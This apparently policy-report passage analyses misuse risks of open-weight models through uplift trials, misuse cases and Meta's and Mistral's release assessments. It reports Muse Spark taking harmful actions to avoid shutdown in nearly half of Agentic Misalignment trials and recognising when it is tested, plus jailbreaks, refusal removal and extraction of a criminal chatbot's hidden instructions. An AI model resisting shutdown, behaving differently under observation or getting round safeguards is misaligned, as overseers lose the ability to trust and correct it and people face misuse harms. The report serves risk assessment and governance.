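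A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), produced a very different result. It gave novices problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, mostly did one long task each. People with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

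The models Zhang and colleagues name, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were again closed. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them despite their safeguards. This suggests that closed models can give out such information too, though most of the questions came from academic tests and did not resemble a terrorist's requests.

The trials' results differ mostly because the tasks were different. A novice can get full marks on a written test by copying a model's correct answer, but still has to keep the cells alive when following a correct protocol in the laboratory. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that the test measured the models' knowledge more than any skill the novices had gained. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the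 two results, interprets them as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

These results probably apply to open-weight models too, after a delay. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o3, so a determined group could have had a comparable downloadable model by the end of 2025. But neither trial shows what a novice could do with the models available now.

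### Novices and hacking

AISI commissioned a similar trial of hacking from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half the participants could use closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

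Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so the results on those attacks can't show whether AI helps.

The models' refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did had to ask at least three more times. An equally capable downloaded model with its refusals removed would not have caused these delays, so the trial may understate how much such a model would help.

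RAND published these results on 28 May 2026, and they were out of date within a month. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published on 25 June, reports a test in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, attempted the same challenges using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person supervising it needed no hacking knowledge and mainly had to deal with frozen programs.

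In the first trial, a chatbot did not help people very much when they did the work themselves. A few months later, closed models could do almost all of the work. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, they should have reached this level between August and November 2026.

No one was defending the simulated networks, so both results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-run company. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that AI helps defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

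One recent trial did use an open-weight model. *Beyond Automation* (2026) recruited 40 people, paired them by experience in testing networks for weaknesses, and gave one person in each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. (Claude Code is a closed lab's tool, but an operator can connect it to a model the lab didn't make.) Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. The researchers also let an agent try, and it failed to get into any machine inside the network. This is a useful check on the RAND result, because an agent that solves every set challenge may still get stuck on a more open-ended one.

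### Reading a null result

| Trial | People | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's hacking trial | 62 employees | Llama 3 405B (open-weight) | Internet only |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from three closed labs | Internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Internet only |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | No AI |
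| *Beyond Automation* | 40 people with varied experience | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | No AI |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Beam and Kimi K3 (both open-weight) | Each other |

Reflection AI's trial is the only one of these that compares a new open-weight model with one that people could already download. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, which was 85% of that group's total.

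Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was small, that its results were not statistically significant, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It treats the result as only one part of its assessment. But it also concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this conclusion because it had no group without AI, so it can't show what either model added. If people without AI would all have scored zero, one participant's score of 56 in five hours may be the most important result in the trial, but the company sets it aside as an outlier.

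Averages and medians are a poor guide to this risk, because a released model may have millions of users, and one who succeeds could do a great deal of harm even if everyone else fails. A small study may easily include no such person. If a model gives decisive help to one novice in ten, there is a 35% chance that a group of ten will include nobody it helps.

The comparison between Beam and Kimi K3 is also hard to interpret, because some of Beam's apparent safety in the trial may come from refusals, which an attacker could remove. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%.

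A better trial of a new Meta or Mistral model would compare three groups: one using the new model, one using the best Chinese model already available, and one using only the internet. Researchers would first remove the refusals from both models. If 6.6% of people succeed at a task without AI, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, or 960 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual standard of significance.

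Few developers will pay for that, and the results might come too late. Hong's team finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time closed labs had replaced most of the models it tested. A company deciding whether to publish weights next month has to rely mainly on worst-case tests like OpenAI's, which take less time and can use the model it plans to release. A trial with people is more useful for checking afterwards whether those tests predict what people can really do.

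## Misuse reports: what has been seen in practice

Reports of real misuse are patchier than trial results, because they depend on someone noticing the misuse and publishing what they found. The best-known cases involving Meta's and Mistral's models are a Chinese military research project, a Russian propaganda network and a criminal chatbot.

### Llama in Chinese military research

Six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutions under the army's Academy of Military Science, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records. They built the resulting model, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported the project for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers had themselves named Llama as the base model in a paper in June.

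The developers of ChatBIT, a model built on Llama, wrote that it outperformed some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. The case is therefore good evidence that people working for the Chinese army wanted to use Llama, but not that the army gained anything from it.

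Meta replied that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, doubted that 100,000 records could achieve much when most models are trained on trillions of tokens. But fine-tuning normally needs far less data than training from scratch.

It is unclear which Llama model the researchers used. Reuters called it Llama 2 but gave the release date of the first LLaMA, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it "Llama-13B". If it was the first LLaMA, the researchers may have used the leaked copy.

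Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state aviation company, described using Llama 2 for work on airborne electronic warfare, and another about using Llama to process police data. These uses all came to light because the people involved wrote papers about them, so the record would not include a military unit that fine-tuned Llama without disclosing it.

### A propaganda network with its own models

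CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news sites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future identified two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with safeguards removed, that the network was probably using to write articles on its own machines instead of using Western AI services. Recorded Future thinks that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence, which reportedly helped pay for the machines. At a web address linked to Dougan, it also found a login page for software that people use to chat with models on their own servers.

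CopyCop set up more than 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025 and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Its stories often spread widely on social media, and those that do are mostly targeted fabrications, such as deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers. CopyCop apparently used Llama mainly to fill the sites with rewritten news. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or appeared on social media by the time of the report.

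Recorded Future describes the changes in CopyCop's methods, including the switch to open models, as "marginal improvements". Llama 3 8B is a small model, and a similar one from another developer could probably have done the same work. The case still fits the critics' argument better than any other involving Meta, because no AI company can close the network's account or read its prompts.

### The Mixtral chatbot

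In October 2024, a seller began advertising a chatbot called WormGPT on a criminal forum and selling access to it through Telegram. The name came from an earlier tool that its makers had shut down in 2023. The seller's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, though some may not have been customers.

In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) investigated a WormGPT variant for the security company Cato Networks. He found that it would write phishing emails and password-stealing code on request. He also got it to disclose its hidden instructions, which named Mixtral, and technical details that matched Mistral's model. He concluded "with high confidence" that it ran on Mixtral. A chatbot's output about itself is not always reliable, but here the instructions and the technical details agree. He also suggested that the seller had fine-tuned it on criminal material,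 but this is more of a guess.

Simonovich documented no victims, and neither did CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, which notes that Mistral had not replied to a request for comment by publication. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public record of AI incidents, still classified the case as one in which AI had directly led to harm. According to the OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), the harm was ongoing because the tools were active and available on forums. Counts based on such a database therefore include some tools that were on sale without documented victims, but only those that reached the news.

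A second seller used the same name for a bot that ran on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It wrote the same kinds of material, so at least in this market, a criminal did not need open weights. xAI could close the seller's account once it knew about the bot, although the seller might open another. Mistral had no way to withdraw Mixtral, and the Telegram channel was probably the easiest way to disrupt the seller using it.

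### Abuse imagery

The clearest evidence of serious harm from open-weight AI comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. This evidence concerns image and video generators from other developers, not Meta's and Mistral's language models.

The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with about 7,000 the year before, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images fell by about a third. The victims are often real children, including survivors of past abuse whose pictures offenders have altered.

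Offenders mostly use open models to make child sexual abuse imagery. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the IWF calls these models "the tool of choice" and reports that people on some criminal forums warn each other against cloud services, where a company might trace them. Some forums ban members who try to use those services. This is fairly direct evidence that monitoring by closed labs deters people, although offenders who do use cloud services have a reason not to mention it on a forum that would expel them.

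The figures are less useful for measuring how much open models have added. The IWF's count depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and much of the material stays on private devices and encrypted networks. Its analysts say offenders quickly started using the open video models released in 2025, but the IWF does not record this systematically, so it can only say that those models may have contributed to the rise.

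### Cases from 2026

By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, and in early October it took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but others remained. A model that doesn't refuse requests is not necessarily meant for crime, and Hugging Face's own team needed a less restrictive model to investigate the July break-in.

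The count also gives no idea of how many people use these models, or for what.

Criminals can also use AI that belongs to somebody else. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models their owners have left exposed, then uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Anyone tracing the requests would reach the victim first. An operator running its own copy of Muse Spark Open or Large 4 has to guard against this itself.

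It can be hard to tell whether a case involves an open or a closed model. Russian-speaking criminals used the coding assistant Cursor to break into seven companies in 2026, including a Belgian chemical company, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fortune (2026). The evidence came from an outside security firm, Gambit Security. Cursor is a commercial service, but its developer has built at least one product on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so a database that listed this as a closed-model case could be wrong.

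None of these reports ties Muse Spark Open or Mistral Large 4 to a crime. That means little so far, because both had been out for less than two months by early December. Mixtral had been public for 18 months when Cato published its findings, and Llama 3 for 17 months when Recorded Future linked it to CopyCop. If that delay is typical, a case involving either new model would not surface until the spring of 2028, and the misuse might have been going on for a year by then.

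### What OpenAI caught, and what it missed

Closed labs can describe misuse in far more detail because they have their users' requests. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran, and described their activity in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The Russian group ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the group also forged documents and presented them as leaks, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and that some of its claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. It also posted batches of social media comments, which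 few people seem to have read.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation category 5 out of 6, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In May 2024, The Record reported that none of the campaigns OpenAI described had scored above 2. The Russian operation's rating seems to rest largely on one hoax. The operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. At least one such event took place, and after a Polish news report, a member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

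ChatGPT may have contributed little to these influence campaigns. The Russians used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce campaign material. The researcher Darren Linvill said they were trying to save themselves work, and "in this case it helped get them caught" (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). He thinks the Iranians gained more, because ChatGPT wrote English good enough for real publications to accept.

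OpenAI's monitoring exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly linked to Russia, and the company passed its information to the authorities. Middle East Monitor, one of the outlets that had published the Iranian group's articles, has since removed the fake authors' pages. OpenAI's monitoring would have found nothing if the Russians had written their reports with Llama on their own machines.

Closed labs can also use their logs to find misuse beyond the request a model refused. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help somebody linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which revealed a much larger effort to suppress dissent. A downloaded model might also have refused to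 help plan the campaign, but no lab would have seen the status reports.

The safeguards also had obvious gaps. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators hid their location. The Iranian group published for about 15 months, from its first known article in July 2025 to its last in October 2026. OpenAI could not establish who was behind it.

A ban also ends only the part of an operation that runs on the lab's own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after action against it and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other video-generating models. OpenAI found that offenders increasingly combine several models. Each lab therefore sees only part of an operation, and offenders can use a downloaded model for whatever part would attract attention.

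### Why the two lists can't be compared

Misuse of a model enters the public record only if somebody else notices it and decides to publish. Closed labs can monitor their users, and OpenAI regularly publishes what it finds, but nobody monitors a model running on a private machine.

The number of published cases is very weak evidence of how much misuse there is, for closed or open models, because nobody knows what share of misuse is discovered. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals run 1,000 operations a year with closed models and 1,000 with downloaded ones. If closed labs catch and publish 5% of the operations on their models, and outsiders discover 0.2% of the rest, the public record will contain 50 closed cases and two open ones. If criminals ran 5,000 operations with downloaded models instead, the record would still contain 50 closed cases and only ten open ones.

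A short list of cases involving Llama or Mixtral is therefore weak evidence that those models are safe, and OpenAI's long list is weak evidence that closed models are worse. Far more people use ChatGPT than run their own models, so it would probably have more criminal users even if the rate of misuse were the same.

The open-weight cases that do surface are also unrepresentative, because they left public evidence. ChatBIT was described in a paper, CopyCop ran websites, and the WormGPT seller had to advertise. Someone who uses a model at home to plan a fraud leaves nothing for an outsider to read. Groups also learn from exposure. Recorded Future (2024) noticed that CopyCop left fewer traces of AI in its articles after researchers and journalists first wrote about the network in 2024.

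The people who publish misuse cases have interests too. OpenAI looks vigilant when it announces a ban, and it has less reason to describe an operation it caught late. Cato sells security products and recommends them in the report that presents its findings on Mixtral. A story about Meta and the Chinese army will get more attention than one about an obscure model and a local fraudster.

Detection bias matters less for the most extreme harms, because people would notice a mass-casualty attack whichever model the attackers had used. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats such an attack as a future event. The lack of one so far is evidence that the risk is low, but only weak evidence, since we would expect few such attacks anyway. If the chance were 5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of three years without one.

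The tools offenders choose may be more informative than the number of offenders caught. The forum members avoid cloud services and CopyCop uses its own machines, which suggests that people who fear exposure value a model nobody else can monitor. Neither example shows how much more harm these people do with such a model.

### What better data would look like

Police could check every computer they seize in fraud cases for AI use and record which models they find. If 10% of the computers had been used this way, a random sample of 500 would measure that rate to within about three percentage points. The sample would include only criminals the police had caught, though usually for reasons unrelated to the model. The results would also show whether criminals use models from Meta and Mistral or prefer Chinese ones, which would help in judging how much a Western release adds to misuse.

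Closed labs could estimate how much misuse they miss by hiring testers to behave like fraudsters on ordinary accounts, without telling their investigators. If the investigators caught 30 of 100 testers, and 60 real fraudsters over the same period, there would be about 200 real fraudsters in total. This would work only if the testers behaved like real criminals. Hosts of open-weight models could run the same test and publish the number of accounts they close for each model, which would cover at least the open-weight use that runs through hosts.

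Incident databases could list tools offered for sale separately from crimes with a known victim. For each case, they could also record who identified the model, on what evidence, and whether an equally good model was already available.

The most useful study would follow particular groups after a ban. OpenAI knows when it closed a group's accounts, and outside researchers can often see the group's websites and posts. If the group's output drops for months, the ban has done some good. If the group continues at the same pace with a downloaded model, that would be direct evidence that open weights had weakened the ban.

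## Company records: how Meta and Mistral decided that a model was safe to publish

Nobody can recall published weights, and reports of misuse may take a year and a half to appear, so the developer's checks before release matter a great deal. In October 2026, Meta and Mistral each judged one of its models safe enough to publish. Meta had a set of written rules for that decision and more than 150 pages of test results on an earlier, closed version of its model. Mistral publicly justified its decision mainly by citing a three-week preview and a high refusal rate.

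### Meta's three risk levels

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in a second version dated 7 April 2026, covers catastrophes in three areas:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Small groups with limited skill make known weapons, skilled groups make more destructive ones, or well-funded groups develop new biological agents.
- **Cybersecurity.** AI makes serious attacks much cheaper, finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software, or runs fraud on a huge scale. The result has to be large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
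- **Loss of control.** People can no longer test a model reliably before deployment, or monitor it afterwards.

For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios describing how it might happen. It then tests whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor. Meta typically tests a version without safeguards and uses the results to assign the model to one of three levels.

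| Level before safeguards | What the model could do | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy it |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy it only once tested safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it would be the decisive factor in one and the planned release allows no adequate safeguard | Keep developing it only if the risk stays acceptable, and deploy it only on the same condition as a "high" model |

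Meta's framework covers only outcomes that are devastating and either immediate or irreversible. Most of the misuse that investigators have documented so far would fall outside it, including a propaganda network's use of Llama to rewrite news. Meta says it handles other harms through separate processes.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as more rigorous than the February 2025 original. The new version is more rigorous in one respect, because more models should count as "high". The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and now it is whether the model would substantially contribute to one. But the consequences of a rating are milder. According to the change log, the instruction for a "high" model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the instruction for a "critical"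 model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta released Muse Spark, which it rated "high" before safeguards, the day after the date on the new version.

The new rule makes sense for a closed model, which the lab can surround with filters and monitoring. With published weights, the protection has to be in the model itself. For open-weight releases, the framework therefore says Meta will also consider attackers who can change the model through further training. Meta says it will train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

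Taken literally, this would rule out publishing almost any model that relies on refusals to lower its risk rating from "high". The refusals would have to survive retraining, and Hossain and colleagues found an attack that defeated refusals in all 21 open-weight models they tested.

The framework's one worked example of adequate refusals is much less demanding. It uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. A model above "moderate" should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the user adds a standard trick for getting around refusals. A model could pass even if it answered 60% of the questions unsafely when the trick was used. Meta says it may require higher rates where the danger is greater.

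### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, explains why the original model rated "high" for chemical and biological risk. The model scored well above experts on practical questions about virology and other laboratory work. Meta also worked with the AI company Faculty on 44 tasks about the points where someone trying to make or use a chemical or biological weapon would normally get stuck.

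Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned at least half the points on average. The version of Muse Spark tested had not gone through the usual safety training, and the testers used a jailbreak to overcome its remaining refusals.

| Tasks | Muse Spark: at least "possibly enabling" | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
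| Making and using chemical agents | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Making and using biological agents | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The open-weight model, which Meta does not name, did about as well as Muse Spark. At least on these tasks, an attacker with an unprotected copy of Muse Spark would therefore have gained little over one who had downloaded the open-weight model, but Meta still rated Muse Spark "high".

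The scores are rough. Meta treats them as a minimum because the models had no web access or other tools. But the experts couldn't agree on which mistakes would ruin an attack, so Meta left fatal mistakes out of the scoring. An answer that would fail in practice could therefore still earn half the points. The unnamed open-weight model also graded all the answers, including its own.

Meta concluded that its safeguards brought the risk down to "moderate or lower". It trained and set up the product to refuse dangerous questions, added ways to detect and deter people who keep trying, and monitored users' behaviour over long periods. The product refused 98% of the 501 BioTIER questions, and more than 90% when testers used each of five standard tricks to get around its refusals, well above the framework's minimum.

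But those figures describe Meta AI, the finished assistant running on Meta's servers, rather than the weights alone. The report also leaves out malicious fine-tuning because users would not have the weights. It postpones a full assessment of new biological agents until a later deployment requires one. These limits were reasonable for a model that people could use only through Meta's products, but they mean the report can't justify publishing the weights.

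Hacking was less of a concern, and Meta rated the risk "moderate". Muse Spark solved 70% of isolated hacking challenges but none of the ten attacks that required moving through several machines.

### From "not suitable" to published

In May 2026 Alexandr Wang called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing". That is consistent with the April report, since two of the three safeguards Meta described there work only while Meta runs the model.

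Meta widened access in steps over the summer. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found the same layered safeguards adequate for a new version, which Meta released within Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next step, an API for outside developers. Meta kept the weights to itself in both releases. In August, Meta said it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark in the coming weeks, eWeek reported. When version 1.3 came out on 2 September, Meta would not say whether it would publish that version's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

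Meta released the weights of version 1.2 on 15 October. It said that the model had received extra safety training, that the results showed "strong safeguards", and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". A downloadable model could fit this description in at least four ways, some much more reassuring than others.

The extra training may have strengthened the model's refusals, which would help against people who type dangerous requests into it. The training would probably do little against someone who fine-tunes the model, a case Meta was supposed to plan for under the April framework.

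Meta may also have kept more of the dangerous knowledge out of the weights. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open shares its base model with version 1.3, so it could come from a newer training run than the April model, with stricter data filtering. This would be the most reassuring explanation, because O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects of filtering can withstand a fair amount of retraining. But Meta had filtered the original Muse Spark's data too, and that model still rated "high". The shared base also means that someone who retrains the published model may be able to recover some of the abilities that made 1.3 better.

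Alternatively, other open-weight models may have caught up. One already matched Muse Spark on the bottleneck tasks in April, and stronger Chinese models came out over the summer. If Meta relied on this, it was arguing from marginal risk, and the April framework is unclear about whether it can. The framework's hacking scenarios compare the cost of an attack with the cost in a world without frontier AI, which would make rival models irrelevant. But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who already have existing AI models. A release could therefore fail one standard and pass the other.

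Meta judged Muse Spark Open under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the thresholds the model met in October may differ from those Meta published in April.

Meta does not say in its announcement which of these explanations applies, so readers cannot tell from it why a version of Muse Spark was safe to download in October if the model had not been suitable in May. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

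Meta could get much closer to an answer by removing the refusals from the published version, training it on biology as the April framework describes, and repeating the 44 bottleneck tasks on both that model and the best one that people could already download. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss before releasing it. If Meta did too, those results matter more than any refusal rate.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before publishing the full report. This order is a problem whatever the report contains, because anyone who finds a mistake in it will be too late to stop the release.

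### Mistral's three weeks

Mistral did almost none of this for its first release. In September 2023 it posted a download link for Mistral 7B on X, and said that the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism. This approach was easier to defend for such a small model. Mistral Large 4 has about 140 times as many weights, and Mistral advertises it as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity.

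Mistral handled Large 4 more carefully. The security companies and state authorities that took part in the preview tested a less moderated version with, in Mistral's words, "expanded cyber capabilities". This was probably the most valuable part of the process, because criminals who download a model can also reduce its moderation, and testing only the fully moderated version would have missed much of the danger.

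The public results of these tests are mostly about how useful the model is. Mistral's release announcement, for example, quotes the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting flaws in source code, at an attractive cost. That helps a customer choose a model, but it does not show how much the weights would help an attacker. State authorities may well have looked into that, but they have less reason than a business partner to publish what they found.

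The preview was also unlikely to stop the release, because Mistral had already promised to publish the weights and kept training the model while the testers worked.

### Refusing attackers and helping defenders

Mistral's 96.6% figure is Large 4's average refusal rate on the hacking-related requests in three public tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. By Mistral's own measurements, the preview refused 95% and Kimi K3 refused 94%, so Large 4 is only slightly ahead of a model that was already available.

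A small failure rate still matters if people can keep asking, and nobody counts the attempts on a private machine. If each malicious request has a 3.4% chance of getting an answer, independently of the others, someone who sends 20 has an even chance of getting at least one answer.

The way people ask matters even more, as Meta's tests of Muse Spark show. The finished product refused 99.6% of severe hacking requests when testers asked directly. Attacks designed to bypass refusals succeeded against the model alone 9% of the time. On a broader set of harmful requests based on StrongREJECT, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time. Mistral's average, which comes partly from StrongREJECT's original requests, is weak evidence of how well Large 4 would resist such an attacker.

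Mistral also claims that the model does legitimate defensive work without unnecessary refusals. The best evidence is a test in which a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. The preview of Large 4 scored 82%, so it can't have refused more than 18% of the tasks. According to Mistral, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the tasks.

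This is an advantage for defenders, but a criminal who claims to be checking a patch may get the same help. The malicious requests in public tests probably make their purpose obvious, which would explain why Large 4 refuses nearly all of them but still does most of the defensive tasks.

Meta's figures show that stronger protections can also block harmless requests. Muse Spark on its own refused 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while Meta AI's default mode, with all its protections, refused 30%. Both security teams and attackers would therefore probably have found the bare model more useful than the product. If Mistral published a refusal rate for harmless questions, its claim about Large 4 would be much easier to check.

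Large 4 would almost certainly have needed more testing under Meta's April rules. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and can't deploy it until it has taken harder tests. The Large 4 preview solved 93% of Cybench, one of Meta's example sets. After the harder tests, it would have stayed at "high" if, for instance, it could take over a realistic company network without triggering an alarm, or exploit a critical flaw in popular software. Large 4 might not be able to do either, but a refusal rate doesn't measure whether it can.

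### How the two processes compare

| | Meta: Muse Spark Open | Mistral: Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, under the April framework | Unclear from its announcements |
| When it promised the weights | August, about two months before release | 6 October, the first day of the preview |
| What the tests cover | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control | Mainly hacking, in the results Mistral has highlighted |
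| Altered versions | In April, Meta tested a version without the usual safety training but did not test malicious fine-tuning; the October announcement doesn't say | Outside testers used a less moderated version, but the 96.6% describes the ordinary one |
| Safety results at release | A model card, with a full report to follow | Refusal rates, benchmark scores and comments from testers |

As written, Meta's process is better than Mistral's. Meta names the people responsible, covers more kinds of danger and states in advance what should happen at each level of risk. Outsiders can compare what the company did with what it said it would do, and this comparison shows that the October announcement leaves something out. It is much harder to tell whether Mistral broke a rule, because it is unclear what result would have made it withhold the weights.

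But Meta's rules leave the decision with people who have an interest in the outcome. Wang, the chief AI officer, also runs the laboratory that builds the models. The director of alignment and risk, who does most of the assessment, reports to him. The new board committee could provide a check if it is willing to overrule Wang.

### What self-assessment can show

A company's tests are most convincing when the results are inconvenient for it. Meta had reason to prefer a lower rating for Muse Spark, so its finding that the unprotected model was "high" risk deserves considerable weight. Mistral's admission, after the preview, that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems deserves similar weight. A result that clears a model for release is weaker evidence, even from honest and competent testers, because a team with a launch date has less reason to keep looking for problems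 once it has an acceptable result.

Meta sets its own safety limits, so it can choose limits that its model already meets. One of its loss-of-control tests, Agentic Misalignment, puts a model in situations where it might take harmful actions, for example to avoid being shut down. The April framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate. Muse Spark's rate was 47.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero. The framework is dated the day before Muse Spark's launch, so Meta may well have known roughly how its model would score. This doesn't prove that Meta chose the limit to fit, but a limit that accepts bad behavior in almost half the trials is hard to justify on other grounds when two competing models showed none.

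Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Muse Spark, said the model recognised tests more often than any other it had seen. In Meta's own tests, the model's output mentioned that it might be being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2% of samples from internal ones. Meta checked 20 evaluations to see whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour and found effects in three, none of which measured dangerous abilities. These findings are fairly reassuring about the biology results, but they are also a reason to distrust refusal rates from public tests, including Mistral's.

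SecureBio, Faculty and others helped Meta design and interpret its tests, and probably improved them. But hiring outsiders provides only limited help, because Meta still decided whether a model was safe to publish.

Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune Muse Spark Open or Large 4 and repeat the companies' tests. But these checks come too late to prevent either release.

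A waiting period would let some of that checking happen before release. The developer would stop training the model, give the exact weights to a few independent testers and publish its full report. It would release the weights 30 days later unless the testers found something serious. Meta's open model was already months behind the closed ones, so customers would have lost fairly little by waiting another month. Mistral would have lost more, because the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro would have come out first. Few companies will accept that disadvantage unless their competitors have to wait as well.

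## Law and public policy: how governments treat published weights

A law could make every developer wait before publishing weights, so that no company fell behind its competitors by being careful. Neither the European Union nor the United States has passed such a law. The EU's AI Act applies largely the same rules to published models as to closed ones. The US has relied on voluntary arrangements, but three bills proposed in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model.

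### The EU's exemption for open-source models

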